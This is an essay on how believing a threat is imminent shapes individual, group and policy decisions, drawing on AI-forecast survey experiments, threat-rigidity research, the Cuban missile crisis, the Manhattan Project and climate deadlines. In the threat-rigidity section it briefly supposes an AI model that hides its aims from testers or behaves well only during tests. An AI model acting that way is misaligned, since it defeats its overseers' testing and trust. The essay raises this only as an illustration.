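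A team that wants to think more concretely can ask its members to do so, which is simpler than adopting an earlier date. When Calderon and colleagues were choosing their questionnaire, they found that asking people to imagine events in concrete or abstract terms changed the scores by 1.42 standard deviations, almost 18 times as much as changing the date did. Some of those people may just have given the answers the instructions called for. Still, whether a manager expects AI in 2028 or 2040, she can encourage concrete thinking by asking her staff how they would shut a system down, or abstract thinking by asking what their tests are for.

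### A direct test with AI forecasts

*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, tested the effect of AI forecasts themselves. In March 2024, Menon and Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions, including software engineers, teachers and nurses. Each of these groups saw a different arrival date (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the fourth group saw no date. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, and answered questions about their worries and the policies they supported.

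Earlier dates generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs, nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had seen a date, those people were more concerned about unemployment caused by technology than the group that had not, but no more supportive of the policies.

UC Merced's article about the experiment, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), is confusing. It first says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but later reports that only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about job loss. The later statement fits the researchers' abstract much better. Reading about AI and jobs seems to have made people a little more worried, and bringing the date forward did not add to that.

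The results don't show that the distant date was the most frightening. One date can pass the threshold for statistical significance while the others narrowly miss it, even if their effects are nearly the same. With four equal groups of 610 people, the threshold for comparing one dated group with the undated group would be about 0.11 standard deviations. If the measured effects were 0.09 for 2026, 0.10 for 2030 and 0.13 for 2060, only 2060 would pass. The average of the three, 0.107, would also pass, because combining the groups lowers the threshold to about 0.09. These effects are invented, but they would produce the results that Menon and Zhang reported.

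The experiment could also have missed small effects. With 610 people in each group, it would detect a difference of 0.16 standard deviations about 80 per cent of the time, but a difference of 0.08 less than a third of the time. We can therefore be fairly confident that an earlier date did not change people's opinions greatly, but much less confident that it had no effect.

An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. Someone who reads that AI will take jobs by 2030 may want the government to start retraining people now, while someone who reads that it will happen by 2026 may decide that retraining would come too late and support it less. A person who favours a basic income as a matter of justice has no reason to change her mind whatever the date.

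### Whether people believed the dates

Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 date may have caused more worry because it was more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. A reader told in March 2024 that AI would be replacing nurses by 2026 could reasonably have doubted it. If she did, the message didn't convince her that disruption was near, and her answers are weak evidence of how she would respond if she believed it was.

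People's stated expectations give some support for this. UC Merced reports that reading about rapid progress led people to predict automation somewhat sooner, but the specific date they read did not meaningfully change when they expected jobs to be automated. The researchers call these beliefs "stubborn", but they list as a limit of the study that they did not directly test how credible people found each forecast.

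Surveys complicate the explanation, because many Americans already expected advanced AI very soon. In *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), the median forecast in 2023 was that artificial general intelligence was two years away. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 49 per cent of American adults expected expert-level AI within two years. For these people, the 2026 date may not have been new information, which would also leave their worries unchanged. Disbelief and prior agreement would produce the same average result, so telling them apart would require comparing people who held different expectations before they read the message.

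People may also expect powerful AI without connecting it to their jobs. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 1,026 Swedes. Only 28.4 per cent thought AI would ever do all types of jobs as well as humans, and most of those who did put it more than 20 years away. Yet 40.9 per cent expected AI to cause a major rise in unemployment. Some of this larger group must have expected AI to take many jobs without being able to do every job, so they would learn little about their own prospects from a date for human-level AI.

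The Swedish and American figures are also too far apart to be treated as a single public timeline. The surveys used different wording and milestones, and the Swedish one first asked whether the event would happen at all. A person who has to name a year may give an early one without having thought about it before, and such an answer is unlikely to guide what she does.

### What changes people's minds about policy

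In three earlier experiments by Zhang, learning about workplace automation also did not increase support for policies that would prepare workers for it, as the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) reports. Research on other risks has often found a similar lack of effect, though the evidence on messages that make climate change feel closer is mixed.

By contrast, the economists Golin and Rauh found in *The Impact of Fear of Automation* that workers' perceived chance of losing their own job to automation affected which policies they preferred and what they intended to do at work. This doesn't necessarily contradict Menon and Zhang. A worker who learns that she has a 40 per cent chance of losing her job has learned something about her own life, while one who reads that AI will arrive in 2030 still has to work out what that means for her, and may decide it means nothing. If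 that accounts for the different results, forecasters who want officials to act should explain how an early date would change the officials' own responsibilities.

In June 2026 Bottan and Preuss registered a newer trial, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned for 1,500 people. It will not settle whether dates matter, because nobody receives a different arrival date. Some participants watch a video on how technology can replace workers, others watch one on how it can make workers more productive, and a third group watches one on an unrelated economics topic. The researchers also vary whether people read that AI may increase the returns to owning businesses and data centres, and whether the questions remind them of advances in AI. Unlike Menon and Zhang's trial, this one includes a measure of behaviour, which is whether participants choose to sign up for help improving their skills. The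 registration contains no results.

### Researchers and officials

A forecast could matter more to safety researchers and officials, whose work involves decisions that depend on timing, than to the people in these experiments. A member of the public can support retraining in a survey and never think about it again, but a labour ministry official has to decide whether to open training centres, which take years to build and may open too late if the event is near. A researcher needs some estimate of the date to choose between a fast project and a slow one.

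Safety researchers also encounter forecasts differently from Menon and Zhang's participants, who read one short passage from unnamed experts. A safety researcher may spend months discussing timelines with colleagues she respects, reading the evidence and watching forecasters she follows change their minds. She is more likely to end up believing an early date, and so to experience whatever effects that belief has. But someone who has already thought hard about timelines may barely react to one more forecast. Forecasters changed their estimates in November because of new evidence from METR, rather than a bare prediction of a year.

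They also have a different danger in mind. Losing a job is familiar, and most people can picture the month after it. An AI takeover has no precedent, so a researcher might still think about it abstractly even if she expects it within two years. Early dates have also become more credible since March 2024, so an official who dismissed 2026 then might take 2028 seriously now.

An experiment with these people would first have to check that the forecast had changed their beliefs. Researchers could then ask each participant to write a plan, and count how many steps named both a person and a deadline and how often the plan referred back to its aim. If participants given an early date wrote more of these steps and referred to the aim less often, both of construal-level theory's predictions would hold for the people whose decisions matter most here.

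## How do groups decide when they believe a threat is close?

Groups make most of the important safety decisions. For example, a board approves a model's release, a committee awards grants, and a cabinet agrees on a treaty position. Group members know different things, so they can catch mistakes that one hurried person would miss, but they can also talk one another into a bad choice. Findings about hurried individuals therefore aren't enough to predict how a group will decide when it thinks danger is near.

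### Threat rigidity

The best-known theory is threat rigidity, which Staw, Sandelands and Dutton proposed in 1981. They argued that a threat to vital interests affects individuals, groups and organisations in much the same way. Threatened people take in less information, from fewer sources, and control passes to fewer people higher up. Both changes make the group more likely to use the response it has practised most.

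Suppose a safety team hears that within a year a model may be able to hide its aims from testers. If the theory is right, the team's leader will stop consulting outside researchers and start making decisions on her own that the team used to discuss. She will then order more of the tests the team already runs, even though the team designed them for models that did not hide their aims.

Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of the 1981 paper, describes an often forgotten part of the theory. Staw and his colleagues expected a group to unite only if it blamed the threat on something outside the group and believed it could win. Members would then support their leader and press one another to agree. If they blamed the group's own failings or expected to lose, cohesion would fall and dissent would grow. So if two safety teams have the same forecast for 2028,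 the one that trusts its plan may stop listening to objections, while the one that thinks catastrophe is nearly certain may become divided.

A familiar response can be the right one when conditions change gradually, because what worked last time will probably work again and the group saves time by not reopening the question. For example, a company that finds an intruder in its network should isolate the machines and cancel the passwords, as its staff have rehearsed. Rigidity does harm when the change is radical and the old lessons no longer apply. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis* (2014) likewise concludes that habitual responses can be effective but often fail against a large, new and unforeseen threat. Advanced AI could pose both kinds of problem. A stolen password calls for the same response whether a person or an AI stole it, but a model that behaves well only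 during tests may call for a new kind of test.

The evidence for the theory is thinner than its popularity suggests. Staw and his colleagues built their case from earlier research, and much of the work on individuals dated from the 1940s and 1950s. More than four decades later, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature in *Old Habits Die Hard*, published in the *Journal of Management*, and found that researchers had often strayed from the theory's assumptions and core arguments and had done little to develop it. They asked for clearer accounts of which threats make people rigid and under what conditions, and for methods that can trace the effects over time and from individuals up to organisations. Which threats count matters a good deal here, because a forecast of danger in two years may not affect a group the way a fire or a collapse in sales does.

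Using a natural experiment and data that tracked firms over time, Asija and Ringov found in *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms' R&D Dynamism* that the threat of losing knowledge can make a firm's research more rigid, though some firms stay adaptable. Experiments on individuals suggest that threat can instead reduce rigidity. When Laycock tied the threat to the decision itself, people were less likely to keep repeating one choice and more responsive to short-term rewards, but they chose worse.

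In *Group Decision Making Under Stress* (1991), Driskell and Salas tested the claim about control. They told each of 78 students at a US Navy technical school that he had a partner, whom he saw on a screen. The partner was either a lieutenant, who outranked the student, or a seaman, whom the student outranked. Some students expected tear gas to enter the room during the task and were told that only their own final answers would count as the team's score. Each student judged which of two checkerboard patterns contained more white, saw his partner's answer, and then answered again. The researchers had arranged for the partner to disagree most of the time.

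| Student's rank relative to partner | Kept his own answer, no stress | Kept his own answer, under stress |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 57% | 41% |
| Higher | 73% | 60% |

Under stress, the higher-ranking students listened to their partner more, by nearly as much as the lower-ranking ones did. They should have listened less if stress gave higher-ranking people more control. But the patterns had almost equal amounts of white, so there was no right answer and deferring did no harm. The partner was also a recording, so it could not become overbearing under stress.

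It can be very dangerous when subordinates defer to a leader who is wrong. Driskell and Salas describe an older study in which airline captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during landing. A quarter of the simulated flights crashed because the first officer failed to take over.

### Settling on an answer too early

Threat rigidity concerns danger, but time pressure alone may make a group settle on an answer too soon. Psychologists call the desire for a definite answer and an end to uncertainty the need for cognitive closure. Arie Kruglanski, who developed the idea, argues that it leads people to seize on an early answer and then freeze, holding to that answer even when later evidence counts against it. Time pressure should strengthen the need, because further thought uses up time that is already short. In a group, anyone who reopens the question delays the answer the others want,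 which gives them a reason to press her to agree.

Researchers often study group decisions with a puzzle called a hidden profile, in which the members can find the best option only by pooling facts that each of them alone knows. Bowman (2002), in *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution*, asked groups of three to choose between two imaginary drugs for lowering cholesterol. He divided the facts like this:

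| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| What each member read | 7 benefits, 4 problems | 4 benefits, 7 problems |
| What the three members knew between them | 9 benefits, 12 problems | 12 benefits, 9 problems |

All three members of each group read the same six benefits of drug A and the same six problems with drug B. But each problem with A and each benefit of B was known to only one member. Before the groups talked, 87 per cent of members preferred A. When Bowman showed all the facts to 49 other people, 82 per cent preferred B.

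Janice Kelly and Steven Karau used a similar task in 1999. They told some groups of three to decide as quickly as possible and others to take as much time as they needed. They also divided the facts among members so that they started out favouring the better drug, mildly favouring the worse one or strongly favouring the worse one. Time pressure improved decisions in groups that started out favouring the better drug, but worsened them in groups that mildly favoured the worse one. It also seemed to improve decisions in groups that strongly favoured the worse drug, which surprised the researchers, but that result was not statistically significant.

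Kelly and Karau explained their results by arguing that time pressure focuses a group's attention on whatever stands out. This makes the decision worse if the facts that everyone knows stand out, but can make it better if a surprising fact from one member does. As Bowman points out, the theory doesn't predict very precisely which facts will stand out, so it can explain either result afterwards.

Bowman also faulted the experiment because none of the groups had felt much time pressure. Kelly and Karau had also asked the hurried groups to imagine reporting to the company's president, which may have made them more careful. He ran a stronger version with 118 groups whose members mostly started out strongly favoring the wrong choice. Groups that chose correctly could win $60 in a lottery, but the hurried ones qualified only if they were also among the fastest. Some groups had to work from memory,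 some kept their fact sheets, and some kept sheets on which Bowman had underlined the facts unique to each member.

| What members had during the discussion | Hurried groups that chose the better drug | Unhurried groups that chose the better drug |
|---|---|---|
| Only their memories | 19% | 20% |
| Their fact sheets | 23% | 45% |
| Sheets with their unique facts underlined | 43% | 71% |

Overall, 16 of the 60 hurried groups chose the better drug, compared with 26 of the 58 unhurried ones. The hurried groups talked for less than four minutes on average, and the others for about 12. Members of hurried groups said they had concentrated more on facts that everyone knew. The published version, *Time Pressure Affects Process and Performance in Hidden-Profile Groups* (2012), reports that groups with fact sheets favoured facts that only one member knew, especially when they weren't in a hurry.

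More time made no difference to groups working only from memory. Hurried groups with underlined sheets did about as well as unhurried groups with plain ones, so knowing who held which facts helped about as much as eight extra minutes. This comparison is rough because each underlined condition had only 14 groups.

These results fit the idea of freezing, but Bowman didn't measure the need for closure. The hurried groups may instead have accepted a greater risk of error for a chance at the prize, just as a grant officer might reasonably spend less time on each small proposal. If so, the experiment measured how much accuracy the groups gave up for speed, but not whether they were wrong to do so.

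Experiments have also produced conflicting results about when time pressure is most harmful. In his doctoral dissertation, *Group interaction and group decision-making*, Karau found that it led to worse decisions only when members strongly agreed on the wrong drug at the start. In the 1999 experiment, the clear harm was to groups that were only mildly wrong. This difference may be partly because members kept their fact sheets in the dissertation experiment but not in the 1999 one. Bowman's groups with plain fact sheets were most like Karau's strongly wrong groups, and time pressure appeared to harm them too.

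This is also the situation most like a safety committee's. Its members have probably all read the same prominent forecast and the same few papers, and they have their documents in front of them, but perhaps only one of them knows that a test the committee wants to fund failed at another laboratory. *The Psychologist* describes an experiment in which hearing other members' first preferences made people worse at using the group's information afterwards, apparently because they paid less attention to it. If the chair opens by asking everyone for a favourite project, the failed test could therefore be less likely to affect the decision, even if somebody mentions it.

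The wider research finds that time pressure has mixed effects on groups. *Time Pressure, Performance, and Productivity* (2012), a review of work on groups, concludes that it generally impairs performance. But Bowman cites a study of product development teams whose work was no worse under pressure, and another of mock juries that reached their verdicts in much the same way whatever their time limit. In *Folding Under Pressure or Rising to the Occasion* (2014), a field study of 111 project teams, the effect of time pressure was nonlinear and depended on how actively the leader managed the team's time.

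### Five days in October 1962

A government or company may be able to gain days rather than the minutes that laboratory groups gained. The Cuban missile crisis is a useful case because President John F. Kennedy secretly recorded many of his discussions. Historians can therefore compare what his advisers favoured on the first day with what he chose later.

On the morning of 16 October 1962, Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The JFK Library transcript shows that a deadline shaped the discussion from the first meeting that day. The secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, asked everyone to accept that any air strike must come before the missiles were operational, because afterwards the Soviets might launch some before American aircraft could destroy them. He thought a strike might kill two or three thousand Cubans. The secretary of state, Dean Rusk,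 doubted that the deadline was so critical, because Moscow would have to consider that firing the missiles would start a general nuclear war.

Rusk proposed either a sudden strike or a public crisis that would give the Soviets a chance to back down. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to strike without warning. Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon thought a quick strike was less likely to provoke the Soviets than a slow build-up. According to Taylor's own record, the State Department's *Memorandum for the record, October 16*, Kennedy was certain that they should at least destroy all the known missiles. In the evening, Kennedy listed the options as hitting the missiles, hitting the aircraft and air defences as well, or invading.

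By 20 October Kennedy was moving towards a naval blockade, which he announced two days later. His advisers had raised the idea on 16 October. That morning, Taylor suggested a blockade as an addition to a strike. In the University of Virginia Press's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, a transcript of that evening's meeting, McNamara describes a blockade combined with open surveillance, while admitting that it had major defects. Over the following days of discussion, the blockade went from a supporting measure to the main plan.

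The days of deliberation also brought new information. The JFK Library minutes for 20 October record that McNamara cited an intelligence estimate, completed that day, that the Soviets would not use force to get their ships through a blockade. That removed one reason to fear that it would lead to fighting at sea. Under Secretary of State George Ball hoped that a blockade would give the Americans time to find out from photographs whether there were any nuclear warheads in Cuba.

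Advisers who disliked the blockade also had time to argue against it. In Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, one objects that it would work slowly and would not remove the missiles already in Cuba. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, wanted an air strike and thought the sooner the showdown came, the better.

The group still felt urgency. In JFK: The Last Speech's *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026), Kennedy agrees that the missile threat was getting worse each day and that they might later wish they had acted sooner. But for much of the week he had little to gain by deciding early. On the first evening, McNamara told him that the earliest possible strike was Saturday 20 October, and that Kennedy could order the forces to prepare without deciding whether to use them. Taylor wanted two or three more days of photographs. Preparing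 kept a strike possible while the group considered other options.

Secrecy also protected the discussion. Kennedy kept to his official schedule to avoid alarming the public. On the first evening, Edwin Martin, a State Department official, warned that Kennedy would have to act immediately once he made a public statement.

The Cuban missile crisis suggests that a few extra days can help a group a lot if it uses them to gather evidence and test its options. But the extra days may not be why Kennedy changed his mind. On the first evening he was already uneasy about a broad attack, which he thought much more hazardous than striking the missiles alone. Taylor had told him that air strikes would never destroy everything, and Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, had urged him that day to explore a peaceful solution before any air strike. Kennedy may have settled on a blockade before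 most of his advisers did and used the later meetings to persuade them.

The Joint Chiefs had the same extra days but continued to favour an attack, so more time helped only those who were willing to reconsider. The Chiefs favoured an attack on 16 October and recommended a massive surprise strike on 19 October. On 27 October, according to Time, they urged Kennedy to attack within 36 hours.

More time didn't make every judgement more accurate. On 16 October, McNamara thought the warheads had probably reached Cuba, though it was conceivable that they hadn't. Eleven days later the Joint Chiefs believed, as the CIA estimated, that none had been delivered. In fact there were 162 Soviet warheads on the island, which Washington learned only about 30 years later. Fidel Castro had also recommended using nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded. These facts make the blockade look wiser than Kennedy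 could have known, but his decision has to be judged on what he did know, including that a strike could provoke Soviet retaliation and that he could still order a strike if the blockade failed.

### When the German bomb disappeared

In the Cuban missile crisis, people worked under urgency for less than two weeks. If a programme continues for years because people believe it is urgent, they also have to notice when the reason for hurrying has gone.

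Fear of a German atomic bomb drove the early pace of the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build one first. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, and they never built an industrial programme. The Allies didn't know this. General Leslie Groves, the project's director, sent a team, the Alsos Mission, to find out how far the Germans had got. The team reached Strasbourg in November 1944, and its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found a large collection of papers there, according to HistoryNet. He concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time.

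The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he thought that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. He recalls in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985) that General Leslie Groves, the project's director, remarked over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, but he stayed because, he said, he could not be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut (quoted in Underwood, 2009, *Joseph Rotblat*).

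That reasoning can make it hard to end a programme that people justify by fear of a rival. If someone thinks a German monopoly on the bomb would be 100 times as bad as the harm of carrying on, she should carry on as long as her work reduces the chance of a monopoly by more than 1 percentage point. Weak evidence that the rival has given up won't change her decision, and she may need evidence as strong as the Strasbourg papers.

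When Rotblat learned late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, he asked to leave Los Alamos. The laboratory's intelligence chief produced a thick file accusing him of planning to give the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. Rotblat showed that much of it was invented, but the chief still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed that he would say he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

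The project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb in July and used two against Japan in August. In his account, Rotblat asks why other scientists who had joined mainly because of Germany did not leave too. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

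These answers support two different explanations. The project may have continued after its purpose was gone because people had become attached to the work. Or it may have gained a new purpose, since the war with Japan was still going on and anyone who thought a bomb would shorten it had a reason to keep hurrying. If Groves meant what Rotblat heard, some of the project's leaders also had a purpose that never depended on Germany.

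The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom the Nuclear Museum quotes, describes a gradual shift from building a deterrent against Germany to building a weapon for first use against Japan. This could have happened because the project's leaders never reconsidered whether the bomb was still worth building, or because they made many small reassessments as the war changed.

Secrecy may have mattered as much as attachment. Scientists who didn't know what Goudsmit had found had no new evidence to act on, and those who did know couldn't learn from Rotblat that he thought it was reason enough to leave. Secrecy kept that argument from spreading at Los Alamos, whereas in the missile crisis it gave a small group room to argue.

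Rotblat's testimony is better evidence about his own decision than about his colleagues' decisions, because he relied on conversations to judge their motives. He also published it four decades later, after a long career of campaigning against nuclear weapons. Still, it shows that one person could revise his decision when the reason for urgency disappeared, while others who had started with the same reason carried on. He wrote in 1985 that he couldn't guarantee he would behave any differently if a similar situation arose.

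## What did deadlines and emergency language do for climate policy?

Climate campaigners have tried to create urgency in public, whereas Kennedy's advisers and the scientists at Los Alamos worked in secret. Since 2018, many campaigners have told whole countries that they must act by 2030. Researchers have tested urgent climate messages on tens of thousands of people, and some have studied what local governments did after declaring a climate emergency.

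### How a range became "twelve years"

For years governments aimed to keep global warming below 2°C. According to Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A*, a United Nations report warned in May 2015 that this limit was too high to avoid some of the more severe effects. The Paris Agreement added 1.5°C as an alternative later that year. In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, published its findings on the 1.5°C limit in *Global Warming of 1.5 °C*.

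Two of those findings involved the year 2030. If the world kept warming at its current rate, it would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, then 12 to 34 years away. In the IPCC's model pathways that kept warming to about 1.5°C, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45 per cent from their 2010 level by 2030 and reached net zero around 2050.

Journalists used "12 years" for two different findings. On the day the UN climate report was published, Oxford Martin School's *Keeping global warming to 1.5°C will require drastic change* (2018) correctly gave 12 years as the soonest that warming might pass 1.5°C. Discover's *Dire New UN Climate Change Report Says Earth Has 12 Years* used the number for the time left to cut emissions by 45 per cent.

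Myles Allen, a lead author of the IPCC report, thought the slogan exaggerated how suddenly the harm would arrive and understated how urgently emissions had to fall. Allen (2019), in *Why protesters should be wary of ‘12 years to climate breakdown’ rhetoric*, put the best estimate for reaching 1.5°C at around 2040. Reaching it by 2030 would require the world to be at 1.2°C already and warming by 0.25°C a decade, so that the remaining 0.3°C took 12 years. He thought this was possible, but that another quarter of a degree would not feel like Armageddon to most of the teenagers then on strike from school. Emissions also had to fall by about half by 2030, so the cuts had to start immediately.

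### The case against a deadline

*Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces the deadline to the 1992 UN climate convention, where governments promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. Officials later defined this danger as a temperature limit. Scientists then found that peak warming rises almost in proportion to all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, so they could convert the limit into a carbon budget, the amount people can still emit. Dividing the budget by current annual emissions gives the number of years until it runs out, which some research institutes now show on a countdown clock.

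Asayama and colleagues accept that years mean more to most people than gigatonnes, and that the deadline may have helped to create the youth climate movement. But they think politicians may extend the deadline instead of meeting it, for example by letting warming pass 1.5°C for a few decades and counting only the temperature at the end. Politicians could also turn to drastic measures such as solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Once a government has declared an emergency, others can use the word to justify measures that campaigners never wanted, including more authoritarian rule.

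A countdown also reduces success to one number, so officials may neglect whether a policy is fair or sustainable. It implies that disaster will strike when the deadline passes, although most climate damage is likely to be gradual or intermittent. If 2030 passes without an obvious catastrophe, some people may stop believing climate scientists, while others may take the deadline literally and conclude that it is too late to act.

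These are predictions in a short commentary, and Asayama and colleagues didn't test them. Some are easier to check than others.

### What a date can coordinate

The deadline also has defenders. Wagner and Samaras, in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, call it "entirely wrong, and oh so right". The best argument for it is that total emissions must stay within a budget, so delaying cuts leaves less time to make them. If the world can emit another 480 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and currently emits 40 billion a year, the budget will last 12 years at that rate, but 24 years if emissions start falling now in a straight line to zero.

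| Years before cuts begin | Budget left (billion tonnes) | Years left to reach zero | Cut needed each year (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 480 | 24 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 280 | 14 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 80 | 4 | 10 |

Each year of delay shortens the time available for the cuts by two years. A minister who has promised only to limit warming by 2100 can delay for five years without appearing to break the promise, but the delay shows up in the carbon budget.

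A shared date also lets a power company, a carmaker and a transport ministry plan for the same year. Arvanitopoulos, Bulian and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that this helps in *Climate policy portfolios that accelerate emission reductions*. They compared 3,917 climate policies in 43 countries between 2000 and 2022 with changes in the carbon dioxide each country emitted per unit of economic output. Emissions fell faster in countries with more policies, and the policies seemed to achieve more where the government also had a long-term target. Targets for an absolute cut in emissions worked better than relative ones. Too few countries had adopted net-zero targets early enough for the researchers to measure their effect.

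However, governments choose their own targets, and a government that is serious about cutting emissions may both set a target and enforce its policies well. The same problem affects a comparison of British local areas. Carbon Copy's *Where Ambition Leads To More Action* reports that emissions per person fell by 9.3 per cent between 2017 and 2019 in areas aiming for net zero by 2030, and by 5.9 per cent in areas aiming for 2050. Much of that fall came before the IPCC report made 2030 famous, so emissions were probably already falling faster in the more ambitious areas.

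This evidence is about targets, which are promises to do something by a date. A government that misses a target can still be held to finishing the work, whereas the "12 years left" kind of deadline that Asayama and colleagues criticise implies that work after the date is pointless. Countries can coordinate around shared dates without implying this. NewClimate Institute's *National action on climate change now covers 89% of GHG emissions* found that national targets and climate laws spread mostly around major international agreements, which suggests that negotiations can supply those dates.

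### Closeness and alarm in 63 countries

It is easier to test whether urgent messages change what people think and do. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 messages or exercises, or to a passage from *Great Expectations*. One message presented climate change as an immediate, local threat and included a question about how it affected people personally. Another described the consequences in alarming "doom and gloom" terms.

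Participants then rated their beliefs and their support for nine policies, and said whether they would share a climate fact on social media. They could also work through up to eight pages of numbers, picking out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid to have a tree planted for each page completed.

| Outcome | What raised it most | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
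| Belief in climate change (0–100) | Making climate change feel close | 2.3 points |
| Support for climate policies (0–100) | Writing a letter to a child of the next generation | 2.6 points |
| Willingness to share information | Alarm | 12.1 per cent |
| Pages of the tree-planting task (0–8) | Nothing | None |

The alarming message was the most effective at getting people to share it, which takes a few seconds. But people who read either that message or the one about closeness then completed fewer pages of the tree-planting task than people who read Dickens. Judging the alarming message only by how widely people shared it would therefore overstate its success.

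Alarm also reduced support for climate policies among people whose initial belief was below about 65 out of 100. This fits the warning from Asayama and colleagues that deadlines appeal to people who are already worried and alienate others. Few people in the sample were below that level, since average belief was about 86. What people say about climate change can also be a poor guide to what they will do about it. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* (Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues, 2024) used data from the same project and found that liberals expressed more belief and more support for policies than conservatives, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they did to plant trees.

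The fall in tree planting could mean that frightening messages leave people feeling helpless, but it could also reflect how long the messages took. Those that reduced tree planting took the longest to get through, and people had signed up for a 15-minute survey. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, while five other messages now seemed to increase tree planting.

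A follow-up controlled for time more directly. Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, gave a further task to participants from six of the countries and analysed results from 3,055 of them. In each round, people could rest for ten seconds or spend that time clicking boxes on a screen to earn more money for charity. Half the rounds benefited a climate charity and half a food charity. Compared with the Dickens group, reading about closeness shifted effort towards the climate charity by 3.6 percentage points, and reading the alarming message shifted it by 3.1 points. The effect of closeness also appeared in a second measure, which estimated how strongly effort deterred each person, but the effect of alarm did not.

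These results make it less likely that alarm paralyses people. They don't show that it makes people work harder for the climate, because the measure was the percentage of climate rounds in which people chose to work minus the percentage of food rounds. Suppose someone would normally choose to work in 60 per cent of the climate rounds and 63 per cent of the food rounds. If the message lowered the food figure to 60 per cent and didn't change the climate figure, the measure would rise by three points without any extra effort for the climate. Cutler and colleagues also excluded almost half of the eligible people who reached the task, mostly because they had missed too many rounds, so the results describe unusually attentive participants.

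The closeness message combined time, place and personal consequences, so we can't tell which of them mattered. When Menon and Zhang changed only the date of a forecast about AI, earlier dates generally made no difference to people's worries or policy views. That is some reason to think that place and personal consequences mattered more than the date.

### The word "emergency"

Campaigners and news organisations have also tried to convey urgency by changing a single word. In *Upping the ante?* (Feldman and Hart, 2021), participants saw news tweets that used "climate emergency", "climate crisis" or "climate change". According to Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021), the choice of term had no effect on fear, hope, support for policies, intended political action or whether people thought they could achieve something together. "Emergency" made the news seem slightly less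 credible and newsworthy.

A larger experiment produced a similar result. In *Should We Change the Term We Use for "Climate Change"?*, Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra (2024) randomly gave 5,137 Americans one of five terms. "Climate crisis" and "climate emergency" made the problem seem no more urgent than "climate change" or "global warming" did, and people expressed more concern when given either of the two older terms. Participants who found a term unfamiliar were generally less likely to express concern or support policies, which may be why the newer terms did no better.

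Both experiments measured immediate reactions. Someone who hears "emergency" every day for years may start to support stronger action, or may stop noticing the word.

### What councils did after declaring an emergency

A government that declares an emergency makes a public commitment, which could affect its decisions even if the word "emergency" has little effect on voters. Local governments began declaring climate emergencies in December 2016. In *Crisis as catalyst*, Hölscher and colleagues (2025) counted 2,366 declarations by 2025, only 109 of which were made after about the start of 2022. Interest had clearly waned, though some of the slowdown may have occurred because most of the keen councils had already declared.

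The best evidence that declarations matter comes from the Australian state of Victoria. *Implications of declaration of climate emergency on Australian local government policy* (2025) used a language model to search more than 90 council policy documents for signs of "climate emergency mode", an existing template for emergency policy. Documents from councils that had declared an emergency contained more of these signs, and the researchers concluded that declarations influence policy and are more than symbolic.

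That conclusion is too strong for this kind of comparison. *Beyond the words*, published by Climate Emergency Declaration, a group that campaigns for declarations, reports that 39 of Victoria's 79 councils had declared an emergency by the end of 2022, and that 38 of those 39 belonged to regional climate alliances. The alliances help councils write climate policy, so their members might have produced similar documents without a declaration. *Motivations and Intended Outcomes in Local Governments' Declarations of Climate Emergency*, an analysis of 300 declarations, lists earlier environmental work among the most common reasons for making one. Nor does having a policy document show that a council's emissions fell.

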